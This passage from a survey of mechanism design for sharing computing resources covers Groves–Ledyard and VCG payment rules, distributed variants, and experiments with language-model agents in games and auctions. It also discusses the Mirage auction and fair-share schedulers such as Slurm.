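With γ = 100, this is about 17 units for whole numbers, 1.7 for steps of 0.1 and 0.17 for steps of 0.01. An operator who raises γ to make play more stable should also accept more decimal places.

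Swarthout and Walker report the same increase in the number of equilibria in two Groves–Ledyard experiments and suggest that it may account for the results. This complicates the case for a high γ, because Chen and Plott's subjects could send only whole numbers. Some of their steadiness at γ = 100 may have come from that restriction, which gave a group little reason to change its messages once it had settled on them. Van Essen and colleagues used steps of 0.01. Rounding also gave Kim's and Chen's mechanisms several equilibria in their experiment, but all were extremely close to the original one.

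## Running a mechanism without a central computer

In every mechanism described so far, the teams keep their valuations private but send all their messages to one operator, which works out the allocation and the bills. Firms that share a network may have no such operator, or no way to reach it in every round. In some newer designs, each agent works out its own allocation and bill from its neighbours' messages. In others, the agents carry out the operator's calculations, which gives them a chance to falsify the results.

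### Actions that affect only nearby agents

Agents need messages only from their neighbours if the actions of more distant agents do not affect them. Sharma and Teneketzis (2012), in *Local public good provisioning in networks*, study networks in which each user's action is a *local public good*, meaning that it affects only some of the other users. For example, a mobile-phone mast's signal to one phone interferes with reception at some other phones but fades before it reaches the rest.

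Suppose team 1 runs a data-heavy job at rate a, which is worth 12a − a² to it. The traffic slows two other teams on the same network switch, reducing the value team 2 gets by 3a and the value team 3 gets by a, but doesn't affect teams on other switches. If team 1 considered only its own value, it would choose a rate of 6. The best rate for the three teams together is 4, where their marginal values of 4, −3 and −1 add up to zero.

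Sharma and Teneketzis in effect run a separate copy of Hurwicz's mechanism for each action, in which the users it affects propose levels and send price numbers. If the three teams in the example all propose a rate of 4 and send price numbers of 3, 4 and 0, team 1 pays 16, team 2 receives 12 and team 3 receives 4. The budget balances even off equilibrium, as long as every action affects at least three users, including the one who takes it.

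The messages are also shorter. If 100 teams each took an action that affected three teams, each team would send six numbers, rather than the 200 it would send if every team had to comment on every action.

The mechanism is individually rational only if the operator can prevent teams that don't take part from running their jobs. Team 1 gains 16 by taking part, compared with zero if it does not run its job. But if it could ignore the mechanism and run the job at a rate of 6, it would gain 36.

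Sharma and Teneketzis explain why their mechanism still needs an operator. A user could calculate its own action and tax from its neighbours' messages, but other users may not have all those messages, so they could not check the result. The operator also has to collect money from some users and pass it to others.

### Summaries in place of distant messages

A limited capacity is harder to divide this way, because a request anywhere in the network leaves less for everyone. Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos adapt the demand-and-price game to agents that receive messages only from their neighbours. The communication network must be a tree, with exactly one path between any two agents, but it can differ from the network whose capacity they share.

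As before, each agent sends a request and a price for each resource it uses. It also sends two kinds of message that stand in for what other agents cannot hear or should not control:

- **Summaries:** For each neighbour and each resource, the agent reports the total that everyone on that neighbour's side of the tree requests. Suppose five teams form a chain and the last three request 2, 3 and 1 hours. Team 4 reports 1 for team 5's side. Team 3 adds team 4's own request and reports 4, and team 2 adds team 3's and reports 6. A tree has no loops, so no request enters a total twice.
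- **Copies:** One neighbour of each agent repeats that agent's request. The agent uses the copy when it adds up total demand, so it cannot change its own scaling factor.

Each agent then calculates its allocation and its bill:

1. It adds up its neighbours' requests, their summaries of the branches beyond them, and the copy of its own request.
2. It multiplies its request by the factor that fits this total to the capacity, as the operator does in the centralised game.
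3. It pays the average price that its neighbours name for each unit, plus a penalty for each error in its summaries and copies. The other price terms work much as they do in the centralised game.

In equilibrium all the summaries and copies are correct, so every agent uses the same factor and every equilibrium gives the best division. The agents that use a resource must also agree on its price. If those agents do not form a connected part of the tree, the agents between them must pass on prices for a resource they do not use.

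The total number of messages grows linearly with the number of agents. With one resource that everyone uses, n agents send 5n − 2 numbers in total, so 100 agents send 498. The centralised game without its refund needs 200 for the same 100 agents.

Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos do not guarantee that the agents will find the equilibrium, and they say it is unclear whether any general process would. With a single resource, for example, each team's best price is the average of the prices its neighbours name, so if the three teams that share 12 GPU-hours all start with a price of 3, they never change it. At that price they want 15 hours in total, so each keeps raising its request to get a larger share, and the requests grow without end. Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos have proposed a process that does converge for a slightly modified version of the mechanism.

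### Longer messages that guarantee convergence

Sinha and Anastasopoulos had already solved this problem with longer messages in *Distributed Mechanism Design with Learning Guarantees* (2017). Each agent sends its own request and a copy of every agent's request, for a total of n + 1 numbers. The copies pass from neighbour to neighbour, and agents pay a penalty for copying incorrectly. The differences between the requests determine how the agents divide the resource, and the sum of the requests determines the price, so the price can change.

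At each step, agents multiply the number they copy by a factor slightly below one, and the formulas for hours and prices undo the scaling. The scaling helps make best replies a contraction, provided the designer knows upper and lower limits on how fast marginal values fall.

Sinha and Anastasopoulos simulated 31 agents on a tree and on a more densely connected random network. The errors shrank exponentially on both, and faster on the denser network. However, the copying factor on the tree was 0.9998, so the reduction in the largest error that the proof guarantees there is at most 0.02% per round.

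With 100 teams, this mechanism needs 10,100 numbers instead of 498. It also balances the budget only in equilibrium. Its model allows negative allocations, so it is unsuitable for a cluster where some teams should get no hours. Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos suggest that their messages may be shorter because their mechanism does not guarantee convergence, but they do not determine the exact trade-off.

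### Agents that do the computing

Both designs assume that agents apply the formulas correctly. In their 2013 paper on groups that share a resource, Sinha and Anastasopoulos acknowledged that removing the coordinator would require assuming that agents pay their taxes and that the allocation can be carried out.

*Distributed Implementations of Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanisms* (Parkes and Shneidman, 2004) drops the assumption that agents compute honestly. The mechanism's designer gives every agent an algorithm to follow. The implementation is *faithful* if no agent can gain by departing from its algorithm while the others follow theirs, even if it knows the others' private valuations. An agent must therefore be unable to gain by misreporting its preferences, tampering with messages it forwards, miscalculating, or any combination of these.

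VCG fails this test if agents share out the calculations carelessly. In the shared-model example, team 3 pays 4.5 on top of its share of the cost, because the other two teams would prefer 7.5 units to nine. If team 3 helped to work out the best level without itself, it could make sure that nobody found anything better than nine. The 4.5 would then disappear from its bill. Parkes and Shneidman propose several remedies:

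- **Partition the work:** Teams 1 and 2 find the best level without team 3, which has no influence on that calculation. Each team also reports its valuation directly to a trusted centre, so that no other team can alter it.
- **Duplicate the work:** Two agents do each calculation. If their answers differ, the centre repeats it and punishes whoever was wrong. Two agents could still give the same false answer, so the centre can also check some answers that agree.
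- **Ask only about preferences:** Agents answer questions such as how much they want at a given price, and the centre checks that the answers are consistent. A lie then has the same effect as claiming a different valuation, which VCG already makes unprofitable.

These remedies still need a centre to enforce the outcome. They also rely on agents to do calculations without payment, although the work is shared because it is demanding. Parkes and Shneidman call this "a tricky place to be". A small payment for each calculation might help, but the designer would have to include it in the analysis of incentives.

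Shneidman and Parkes applied the approach to internet routing in *Specification Faithfulness in Networks with Rational Nodes*. *BB-M-DPOP* introduces M-DPOP as the first distributed optimisation protocol to implement VCG faithfully.

### A distributed VCG mechanism

Zhong and Angeli (2025), in *A Truthful Mechanism Design for Distributed Optimisation Algorithms in Networks*, combine VCG with existing algorithms in which neighbours exchange data until they agree on a decision. Their mechanism works with any such algorithm that uses gradients, meaning the slopes of the agents' cost or value curves. In the shared-model example, it works as follows:

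1. The teams run the algorithm four times, once all together and once without each team. A team may use a false valuation.
2. At the last step, each team reports the level it has reached in every run it took part in. A central authority takes the median for each run, which gives nine units with everyone and 7.5 without team 3.
3. The authority announces these levels, and the teams report what each is worth to them.
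4. The authority uses the reported values to calculate the VCG payments.

If each team must use the same valuation in all its runs, honesty is best, apart from a small error, whatever valuations the others use. The error arises because the algorithm stops after a finite number of steps, and it shrinks with more steps.

Zhong and Angeli also consider *malicious* agents, which want to reduce other agents' payoffs as well as increase their own. Such an agent can use a different valuation in each run. Suppose team 1 overstates by 200 its gain from 7.5 units, the level chosen without team 3. Team 3's bill rises by 200, turning its net gain of 130.5 into a loss of 69.5, while team 1's bill stays the same. If all agents can do this, the only equilibria in non-random strategies leave one agent in the game, which decides the outcome alone.

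In the improved version, each agent must also send the authority its current decision and gradient at each step of every run. The authority checks whether all of an agent's data could come from a single valuation with diminishing returns, and fines the agent if they could not.

This limits malice but does not eliminate it, because an agent can still add a constant to its valuation in one run without affecting the gradients. In the example, teams 1 and 2 can each exaggerate the value of 7.5 units by up to 2.25 before their reports become inconsistent with diminishing returns. Together they can raise team 3's extra charge from 4.5 to 9. Team 3 would still do better to stay, gaining 126 rather than the 123.75 it would gain if it left the mechanism but still used the model and paid its equal share. Zhong and Angeli prove that joining is always worthwhile in this sense, up to the same small error.

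Zhong and Angeli's proof assumes that agents avoid anything that might trigger the check, and that they choose their valuations before the algorithm starts. It does not cover an agent that watches its neighbours and changes its valuation during a run, or one willing to pay a fine to hurt another agent. The first case seems quite likely when software takes part, and Zhong and Angeli leave it for future work.

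A simulation tested the mechanism on four electric cars that coordinate their charging over 24 hours. In the simulated cases, each car did best by using its true cost parameter. When one car became more malicious, its own payoff fell faster than the others'. These results are encouraging, but the test was small, the cars had similar cost functions, and the check covered only the last few of the 300 steps.

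The authority no longer searches for the best decision, but it still publishes the algorithm, selects the outcomes, checks the data and sets the payments. It may also receive much more information than an ordinary VCG operator. With three teams, one level to choose and 300 steps, each team would send it about 1,800 numbers, while an operator that already knew the shape of the valuations would need only one number, A, from each.

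### Three teams on a line

Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos illustrate their mechanism with three agents on a line. Suppose the three teams sharing 12 GPU-hours communicate this way, with team 1 in the middle. In one equilibrium, they send the following messages.

| Team | Request | Price | Summaries | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (middle) | 6 | 4 | 4 for team 2's side, 2 for team 3's side | 4 for team 2, 2 for team 3 |
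| 2 (end) | 4 | 4 | 8 for team 1's side | 6 for team 1 |
| 3 (end) | 2 | 4 | 10 for team 1's side | None |

Every team calculates a total demand of 12, so all three get what they request. They pay 24, 16 and 8, a total of 48. The mechanism guarantees only that total payments are not negative. It does not return the 48 to the teams, so someone outside the group has to receive it.

Off equilibrium, the teams' total hours may exceed the capacity. If team 3 requests four hours by mistake, team 1 hears this and reduces its share to 5.1 hours. Teams 2 and 3 still rely on team 1's old messages and take four hours each, which brings the total to 13.1. A central operator would have scaled all three requests by the same factor.

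The teams also differ in what they can verify:

- **Team 1** hears every message, so it can check everyone's hours and bills.
- **Team 2** can check its own hours and bill, and whether team 1 has reported its request correctly. It cannot check team 1's hours, because they depend on team 3's request, which it knows only from team 1.
- **Team 3** can check its own hours and bill, and team 1's reports of its request. It can also work out team 2's scaling factor, which depends only on team 1's message, but it does not hear team 2's request directly.

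Suppose team 1 tells team 2 that team 3 has requested nothing, but tells team 3 the truth. Team 2 then calculates a total demand of 10, takes 4.8 hours and expects team 1 to take 7.2. Team 1 owes a penalty of 4 for the false summary, but neither team 2 nor team 3 has the messages needed to calculate team 1's bill. Teams 2 and 3 could expose the lie by comparing the messages they received, but they can communicate only through team 1.

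## What the mechanisms assume about utilities, and how language-model agents behave

In the last example, Team 1 exploits the way messages travel by lying. A mechanism can also fail because the teams don't fit the theory's assumptions. The guarantees assume that a team's utility is its value minus its payment, and most assume that each extra unit is worth less than the last. They also assume that each team pursues only its own utility and makes no side deals. Nash equilibrium also requires that the teams know one another's preferences or have time to learn.

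### Budgets and the value of money

Quasi-linear utility assumes that agents have no spending limit. Suppose the three teams share 12 GPU-hours and an outside owner keeps the payments. Without limits, the price is 4 and the teams get 6, 4 and 2 hours. If team 1 can spend only 12, the price falls to 3 and the teams get 4, 5 and 3 hours. Another hour is then worth 6 to team 1 and 3 to each of the others, and the total value falls from its maximum of 76 to 73. The division is still Pareto-efficient, because team 1 has no money left to buy another hour.

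A budget limit can also give a team a reason to misreport under VCG. In the shared-model example, team 3 owes 40.5 if it reports honestly. If it can pay at most 36, it should report an A of 25 instead of its true value of 28. This lowers the level from 9 to 8.5 units and the bill to exactly 36.

If the value of money depends on wealth, the best level depends on who pays. Suppose team 3's marginal value at nine units is 10 when it pays 39 under Groves–Ledyard taxes, but only 7 when it pays 90 under Lindahl bills, because the larger bill means giving up something more important. Nine units is then efficient in the first case but too many in the second, where the marginal values add up to 9 and a unit costs 12. Kim's instability result also concerns such preferences.

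### Jobs that need all their GPUs

Now suppose the cluster has 12 GPUs, and team 1 has one job, worth 30 with eight GPUs and nothing with fewer. Teams 2 and 3 value GPUs as they valued GPU-hours before, and can use fractions of a GPU. Team 1 will buy eight GPUs at any price up to 3.75 per GPU and none above that.

| Price per GPU | Team 1 wants | Team 2 wants | Team 3 wants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
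| 1 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 20 |
| 3.75 | 8 or 0 | 4.25 | 2.25 | 14.5 or 6.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

No price brings total demand to 12 GPUs. At prices up to 3.75 the teams want at least 14.5 GPUs, and at higher prices they want fewer than 6.5. The best plan is to run the job and give the other two teams three GPUs and one, for a total value of 55, compared with 49 without the job. But teams 2 and 3 would want just four GPUs between them only at a price of 5, and the job would then cost 40. An equilibrium of the demand-and-price game requires a common price at which every team wants exactly what it gets, so the game has no equilibrium here.

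VCG can still find the best plan, because it compares whole allocations instead of marginal values. The teams would pay totals of 24, 10.5 and 4.5, which is 3, 3.5 and 4.5 per GPU.

Public goods can have thresholds too. Suppose a shared model is useless with fewer than six units of compute, and the operator uses the Groves–Ledyard tax with γ = 12. If all three teams send zero, team 3 could reach six units alone, but it would pay 168 for a model worth 132 to it. Either of the other teams would lose even more by doing the same. All three sending zero is therefore an equilibrium, in addition to the efficient one, so the mechanism no longer achieves full implementation. At γ = 6, team 3 would pay only 96, so it would reach six units alone rather than send zero.

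Even when values are concave, the stability results need limits on how quickly marginal values fall.

### Self-interest and side deals

The Groves–Ledyard equilibrium still holds under some departures from self-interest. Suppose team 1 also wants to raise or lower the other teams' combined utility. At the equilibrium, a small change in its message leaves its own utility unchanged. Total surplus doesn't change either, because the level already maximises it. Since the budget always balances, the others' combined utility also stays the same, so team 1 has no reason to change its message. Malicious agents did more damage in the distributed VCG mechanism, where one agent could raise another's bill at no cost to itself.

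The equilibrium is less robust when a team cares about one particular other team, perhaps because the two have the same owner or have agreed to share their gains. At γ = 6, teams 1 and 3 can both send 5 while team 2 still sends 2.

| | Team 1 | Team 2 | Team 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message without the deal | 3 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Tax | 30 | 39 | 39 | 108 |
| Utility | 87 | 24 | 132 | 243 |
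| Message with the deal | 5 | 2 | 5 | 12 |
| Tax | 39 | 66 | 39 | 144 |
| Utility before the side payment | 81 | −18 | 153 | 216 |
| Utility after team 3 pays team 1 13.5 | 94.5 | −18 | 139.5 | 216 |

Teams 1 and 3 each gain 7.5, and team 2 loses 42. Team 2 loses its rebate because the other two send the same number, and it pays a larger penalty because that number is further from its own. Teams 1 and 3 receive the penalty as rebates. Team 2 cannot protect itself by changing its message, since at γ = 6 its best message is 2 whatever the others send.

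A higher γ makes such deals more profitable. If γ is above 24 and team 2 does not change its message, the partners can increase their joint gain without limit by sending ever higher numbers, because team 2's penalty grows faster than the partners' losses from an oversized model. An operator who raises γ for stability should therefore also cap the numbers that teams can send.

The partners have a reason to cheat each other. Team 1 would gain another 12 if it went back to sending 3 while team 3 still sent 5, so the deal needs an enforceable contract or enough future rounds for team 3 to retaliate.

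### Deciding only once

Teams that decide only once cannot learn from earlier rounds. Suppose three teams use Walker's rule once, and each assumes that the other two value the model as it does. They send 3, 2 and 4. The resulting level, nine, is correct only because their marginal values all fall at the same rate. The bills are 54, 27 and 27 instead of 36, −18 and 90, so team 3 pays less than a third of its Lindahl bill.

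### What the designer must know to escape Green–Laffont

VCG works in a single round but, by the Green–Laffont impossibility, cannot balance the budget in general. Nakamura (2026), in *Information Requirements for Resolving Implementation Impossibilities*, works out how much extra information would overcome this impossibility while allowing all quasi-linear preferences and requiring that no agent lose by taking part.

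The operator needs only an estimate, r, of the largest surplus that the n agents could achieve together. The mechanism works as follows:

1. The operator announces r, and the agents report their valuations.
2. If the best option's reported surplus is at least (n − 1)/n of r, the operator carries it out. Otherwise nothing changes and nobody pays.
3. If the option goes ahead, each agent receives the sum of the others' reported values minus (n − 1)/n of r. A negative result is a payment.

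Honesty is best for the same reason as under VCG. If the option goes ahead, each agent gains the total surplus minus (n − 1)/n of r. In the shared-model example, let each team's value be net of an equal share of the cost. The largest surplus is 243, and different estimates lead to these results:

| Estimate r | Decision | Each team's gain | Money left with the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | Nine units | 83 | −6 |
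| 243 | Nine units | 81 | 0 |
| 270 | Nine units | 63 | 54 |
| 390 | No model | 0 | 0 |

If the operator must never run a deficit, the estimate can be up to one and a half times the true surplus. Nakamura proves that no coarser information would be enough. When the surplus rises by 1, every team's gain rises by 1. If no team loses when the surplus is at the bottom of its possible range, each of the three teams therefore gains at least the width of the range when the surplus is at the top. Without a deficit, their total gain cannot exceed the surplus, so three times the width cannot exceed the top, and the bottom must be at least two thirds of the top.

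With 100 teams, the highest level can be only about 1% above the lowest. Exact balance is harder still because the teams' combined gains rise n times as fast as the surplus, so the two can be equal at only one level, which the operator must know exactly.

This precision makes the method most useful for small groups. The estimate must also come from outside the mechanism. A lower r leaves the teams with more money, so they would understate the surplus if the operator asked them to estimate it. Nakamura suggests that a mediator in a boundary dispute between farmers could use land records and crop yields. A cluster operator might use results from earlier training runs. A bad estimate can cause a deficit or stop a worthwhile project, but it never leaves an honest team worse off than if it had stayed out.

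### Language models without a stated goal

If a company uses a language model to send its messages, the theory applies only when the model pursues the company's interests. In many experiments, researchers have instead given models a game to play and observed their behaviour.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of the same model play a public-goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute to a common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally, so in a group of seven, each contributed token returned 0.23 tokens to its contributor. Agents could also join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another. The prompt explained the rules but did not tell the models what to aim for.

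Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, DeepSeek-V3 14.3 and GPT-4o 13.7. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, generally contributed less. OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 5.4 tokens and contributed five or fewer in 69% of its decisions. Because all seven copies contributed little, it also earned less than Llama, at 39.8 tokens per round compared with 46.8.

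These results show how the models behaved by default, without a stated goal. Neither generosity nor free riding therefore counts as a mistake, and an operator cannot tell which utility function the agents were maximising. The evidence is limited for o1-preview and the high-effort version of o3-mini, which had only one run each.

### Models told to maximise their own score

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told each agent to maximise its own points. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played four games in which individual and group interests conflict, including the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public-goods game. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

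Tewolde and colleagues compared the original games with versions that had extra rules. They use "mechanism" to mean these additions to an existing game, not a message game designed from scratch. On their scale, 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% when everyone cooperates.

| Addition to the game | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Repeated play with the same partners | 59% |
| Changing partners, with a record of each partner's past play | 32% |
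| The same, with a longer record that includes the partners' own past partners | 23% |
| A mediator that acts for the players who delegate to it | 70% |
| Contracts that make payments depend on actions | 80% |

In the original games, every model except GPT-4o, including those without reasoning, defected almost all the time. The stated goal may explain why the gap between reasoning and non-reasoning models disappeared. Tewolde and colleagues suggest another explanation: developers may now train even their non-reasoning models on earlier models' reasoning.

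Contracts did best but divided the gains unevenly. Gemini without reasoning earned 114% of the cooperative payoff and Claude 56%. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated users switching to whichever models had earned more, average payoffs rose to about 99% or more under repetition, mediation and contracts.

This is good evidence that recent models respond to incentives when they have a clear goal. But Tewolde and colleagues point out that universal defection is still an equilibrium, so none of these additions achieves full implementation. The players knew one another's payoffs, unlike teams with private valuations. Contracts and repeated play would also let two teams enforce a side deal against a third.

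### Prompts that change behaviour but not incentives

In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) multiplied every payoff in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by 0.1, 1 or 10. This scaling leaves every best reply the same, but the models behaved differently. GPT-4o defected more when the stakes were lower, while Mistral Large tended to defect more when they were higher. In a public-goods game, GPT-4o agents with a cooperative personality contributed much more often when prompted in English than in Vietnamese. With a selfish personality, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Claude 3.5 Haiku contributed at most about 2% of the time in either language.

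Huynh and colleagues also tried to identify the models' strategies. They trained a classifier on artificial players that each followed one strategy: always cooperate, always defect, copy the other player's last move, or repeat a move only after a good result. The classifier was about 94% accurate when 5% of moves were random. It most often matched GPT-4o to repeating a move only after a good result, in 34% of cases, and to always defecting in only 10%.

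Such labels are uncertain because the games lasted only ten rounds and there were few runs. If both players cooperate throughout, three of the four strategies fit equally well. Huynh and colleagues describe the numbers in the dilemma as payoffs in their method but as penalties in their results, which reverses the cooperative choice. They suspect that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes maximised penalties by mistake.

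*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that VCG cannot guarantee honesty when an agent's preferences depend on its prompt, because the mechanism assumes that each agent has a single valuation. This seems too pessimistic if the agent acts for a company whose valuation is fixed. Reporting that valuation accurately is then still best for the company, but it needs to check that the agent reports the same valuation under different prompts.

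### Training models to contribute

A designer who controls the models can train them to cooperate. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Everyone Contributes!*, had three small models work on a task in turn, each seeing the previous model's answer or all the earlier answers. Each model's reward had four parts:

- a deduction for the computation it used
- a bonus that rose with the square of its own answer's score
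- a share of the final answer's score
- a penalty for every model if the final score was below a threshold

Liang and colleagues prove that, with large enough bonuses and penalties, the game has a unique subgame-perfect equilibrium in which every model contributes and the task succeeds. The proof assumes that producing better answers takes increasingly more effort. It also assumes that every answer has a positive score, which already rules out contributing nothing.

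They then used reinforcement learning to train a controller for each model on these rewards. When each model saw only the previous answer, the scheme raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from 79% to 93%, and on a general knowledge test from 72% to 78%. However, mathematics accuracy fell to 66% or 71% when the smallest model answered last.

The scheme looks useful for a company that owns all the models. It does not address private valuations, because the designer chooses the rewards and measures the scores. Separate firms would not let the operator retrain their agents to care about the group. The improvement may come partly from training on the tasks rather than from the equilibrium.

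### Tests of actual payment rules

The closest tests of the mechanisms in earlier sections use VCG to sell a single item. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, and honest bidding is again a dominant strategy.

In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) gave three bidders private values between $0 and $49. All four main models bid too little on average. The models' most common plan was to bid slightly below value to leave a profit, which makes sense only when winners pay their own bids. The errors shrank when the price instead rose step by step and each bidder only had to decide whether to stay in.

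| Model | Average shortfall with sealed bids | Average shortfall with a rising price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $0.50 | $0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $1.60 | $1.20 |
| GPT-4o | $3.30 | $0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | $5.30 | $0.30 |

A short explanation that the bid decides whether a bidder wins, not what it pays, reduced the average error in sealed bids from $3.20 to $1.95. Asking the models to think about their opponents' bids increased the error from $3.16 to $3.93. The explanation's benefit narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance after correcting for the 20 prompts tested. These are older models, and Zhu and colleagues report that more capable ones already bid close to their true values.

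Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran a similar auction 30 times with each of two models. The bidder with the highest value, 90, bid 90 every time when it used Llama 4 Scout, but only once when it used Llama 3.1 8B. It always won, because its lowest bid, 75, exceeded the next-highest value, 65. If a rival had valued the item at 80, the bid of 75 would have given the item to that lower-value bidder. An operator should therefore check the bids as well as the outcomes.

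There appears to be no published test of language models under the Groves–Ledyard or Walker rules, or under VCG for a public good. The auction results may not carry over, because no advice is as simple as "bid your value" when the best message depends on what others send. It may be better to have the model estimate its owner's valuation and have ordinary software calculate the best reply.

The laboratory designs would be easy to adapt for language models. Each model could receive one of the three A's, a profit calculator and a record of past messages. Running the game at γ = 1 would show whether the models respond only to the last round or average over several rounds, as the students seem to have done.

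## Auctions, posted prices and schedulers for computing time

Researchers have bid for scarce computing time since the 1960s, and their behaviour is the best available evidence of what real users do under payment rules. The earliest case known to AuYoung, Buonadonna and colleagues (*Two Auction-Based Resource Allocation Environments*, 2008) is Ivan Sutherland's futures market for time on Harvard's PDP-1 computer. Sutherland described it in 1968, when several researchers were working on automatic prices for shared machines. Interest soon faded because the schemes were complicated and the users of a machine that one institution controlled mostly cooperated anyway (Shneidman, Ng and colleagues, *Why Markets Could (But Don’t Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems*, 2005).

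Regev and Nisan (1998) built Popcorn, an online market for computing, and tried auctions in which one or both sides bid. Their findings favoured these auctions but rested on analysis and simulation. Shneidman and colleagues complain that earlier markets never had a real field test.

### How users gamed the Mirage auction

From December 2004, the Mirage system auctioned time on 148 wireless sensors at Intel Research, which outside projects could also use. It received 322 bids in four months and allocated 312,148 node-hours to 11 projects, according to *Addressing Strategic Behavior in a Deployed Microeconomic Resource Allocator* (Ng, Buonadonna and colleagues, 2005). Each bid specified a number of sensors, a duration of up to 32 hours, a range of start times and a price. Every hour, the system sorted the bids by price per node-hour and fitted in as many as it could. Winners paid what they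 had bid.

Bids per node-hour differed by a factor of more than 10,000, and prices rose exponentially before conference deadlines. A queue would have ignored these differences. But the designers knew that their auction was not strategyproof, and users found four ways to exploit it:

- **Bidding low when demand was low.** Some users bid less than their true values when they saw little demand. One often bid just 1 or 2 credits when there were no other bids.
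- **Raising bids later.** This should have corrected the low bids, but users rarely changed a bid more than once, so the auction could close with bids that understated their values.
- **Asking for less time.** The system sold time up to 72 hours ahead. Once it had sold all of that, a 16-hour slot opened up before a 32-hour one, so a shorter request won whatever its price. Users undercut one another until the winning requests lasted only two hours.
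- **Splitting a request.** In April 2005, one project bid 1,590 credits for 97 sensors for 32 hours, or 0.51 per node-hour. A rival wanted the same 97 sensors for four hours. It bid 130 credits for 40 of them, which was 0.81 per node-hour and won. No other request for 97 sensors could then fit, so the rival took the remaining 57 with bids of 5 and 1.

The rival in the last case paid 136 credits in total, or 0.35 per node-hour. A single bid for all 97 sensors would have had to exceed 199 credits.

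VCG would remove the incentive for these tricks in a single auction, but finding the best combination of bids is computationally intractable in general. Ng and colleagues note that VCG is no longer strategyproof if the operator uses an approximate solution. A repeated auction is harder still, because users can also choose when to bid.

Mirage did balance its budget, using a virtual currency. The system divided the winners' payments among all accounts in proportion to their fixed shares, and taxed savings above a set level to stop idle users from hoarding credits. A project with a tenth of the shares therefore got back a tenth of whatever it paid. Quasi-linear utility fits such a currency poorly, because a credit is worth more just before a deadline than just after.

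### Why markets had not caught on

Shneidman and colleagues thought that markets suited shared systems where demand regularly exceeds supply. They expected the main obstacles to come from users rather than from auction theory. A user has to predict how much computing a job needs and decide what it is worth, for example the value of four hours a week before a deadline. A community also has to agree on whether to aim for efficiency or to favour small projects or newcomers. People may accept a worse allocation if the system is simpler.

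They suggested paying with real money, since virtual currencies are prone to shortages and inflation. They admitted that researchers dislike losing computing time to colleagues with more money, though research grants already have a similar effect. Most of these obstacles apply equally to message games. A Groves–Ledyard message is only one number, but a team can't choose it well without knowing what another unit is worth.

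A design Yolken helped develop makes the task easier by selling long-term quotas instead of time for individual jobs. Users submit bids once, and software simulates a *clock auction*, which raises prices until demand no longer exceeds supply. The operator sets lower starting prices for clusters with spare capacity, which gives users a reason to move there. It repeats the auction at regular intervals, so users can change their plans in response to prices. The process is much slower than scheduling, but long-term quotas don't have to be set within the hour.

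### Fair shares without money

Universities mostly give their researchers computing time for free, so they need ways to ration it other than by price. Under proportional sharing, each user has a weight and gets a share of the machine in proportion to it. *Markets are Dead, Long Live Markets* points out that users cannot choose their own weights, because everyone would ask for the highest.

Slurm, a common scheduler for research clusters, ranks waiting jobs by a weighted sum of factors such as age, size and priority class. A "fair-share" factor lowers the priority of users who have recently used a lot of computing time. Smaller jobs may fill gaps in the schedule if they do not delay the jobs ahead of them.

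The conference slides *FAIR-Compute* (Zachariadis, 2026) compare how three universities share computing time. Harvard allocates proportional shares, MIT gives groups rights over hardware they own, and Cambridge offers paid tiers. Groups with small shares at MIT have their jobs interrupted more often. Cambridge's tiers raise the question of whether wealth should buy priority.

Sharing is harder when users need several resources in different proportions. *Dominant resource fairness*, which Ali Ghodsi and co-authors proposed in 2011, takes the largest fraction that each user receives of any resource and makes those fractions equal across users. Suppose two teams share 12 GPUs and 96 processor cores. Every job needs one GPU, but team 1's jobs need 4 cores each and team 2's need 16. Dominant resource fairness lets team 1 run eight jobs and team 2 run four, which gives team 1 two-thirds of the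 GPUs and team 2 two-thirds of the cores.

| | Fraction of GPUs per job | Fraction of cores per job | Jobs if each team gets half the cluster | Jobs under dominant resource fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | 1/12 | 1/24 | 6 | 8 |
| Team 2 | 1/12 | 1/6 | 3 | 4 |

Team 1 gets two thirds of the GPUs and team 2 gets two thirds of the cores, and each runs more jobs than it could on half the cluster. Reporting a job's needs truthfully is a dominant strategy here as long as jobs need resources in fixed proportions. If team 1 claims 8 cores per job, it can run only 6 jobs. If it claims 2, it gets 8 GPUs but only enough cores for 4 jobs.

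A team can still gain by pretending to be two users. If team 1 opens a second account, it averages 9.6 jobs and team 2 only 2.4. The rule also doesn't account for the value of each job. If team 2's jobs are worth 10 each and team 1's are worth 1, the fair division is worth 48, but running six of team 2's jobs and none of team 1's would be worth 60.

Users gain from misreporting more often when they state how long a job will take. Slurm kills a job that exceeds its stated limit, so users ask for extra time. *FAIR-Compute* (Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the same project, treats the extra time as a form of insurance.

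Suppose a job worth 100 usually takes four hours, but takes six hours one time in ten. A four-hour limit gives an expected value of 90. A six-hour limit guarantees that the job finishes. If the longer limit adds five hours of waiting, and each hour reduces the job's value by 1, the expected value is 95. A charge of 3 per unused hour would lower that to 89.6, so the user would choose the four-hour limit. But the scheduler would then kill one job in ten after four hours of work. Zachariadis and colleagues recommend mild penalties that users can appeal against, with a grace period for newcomers. They have not yet simulated how users would respond.

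### What a posted price has to get right

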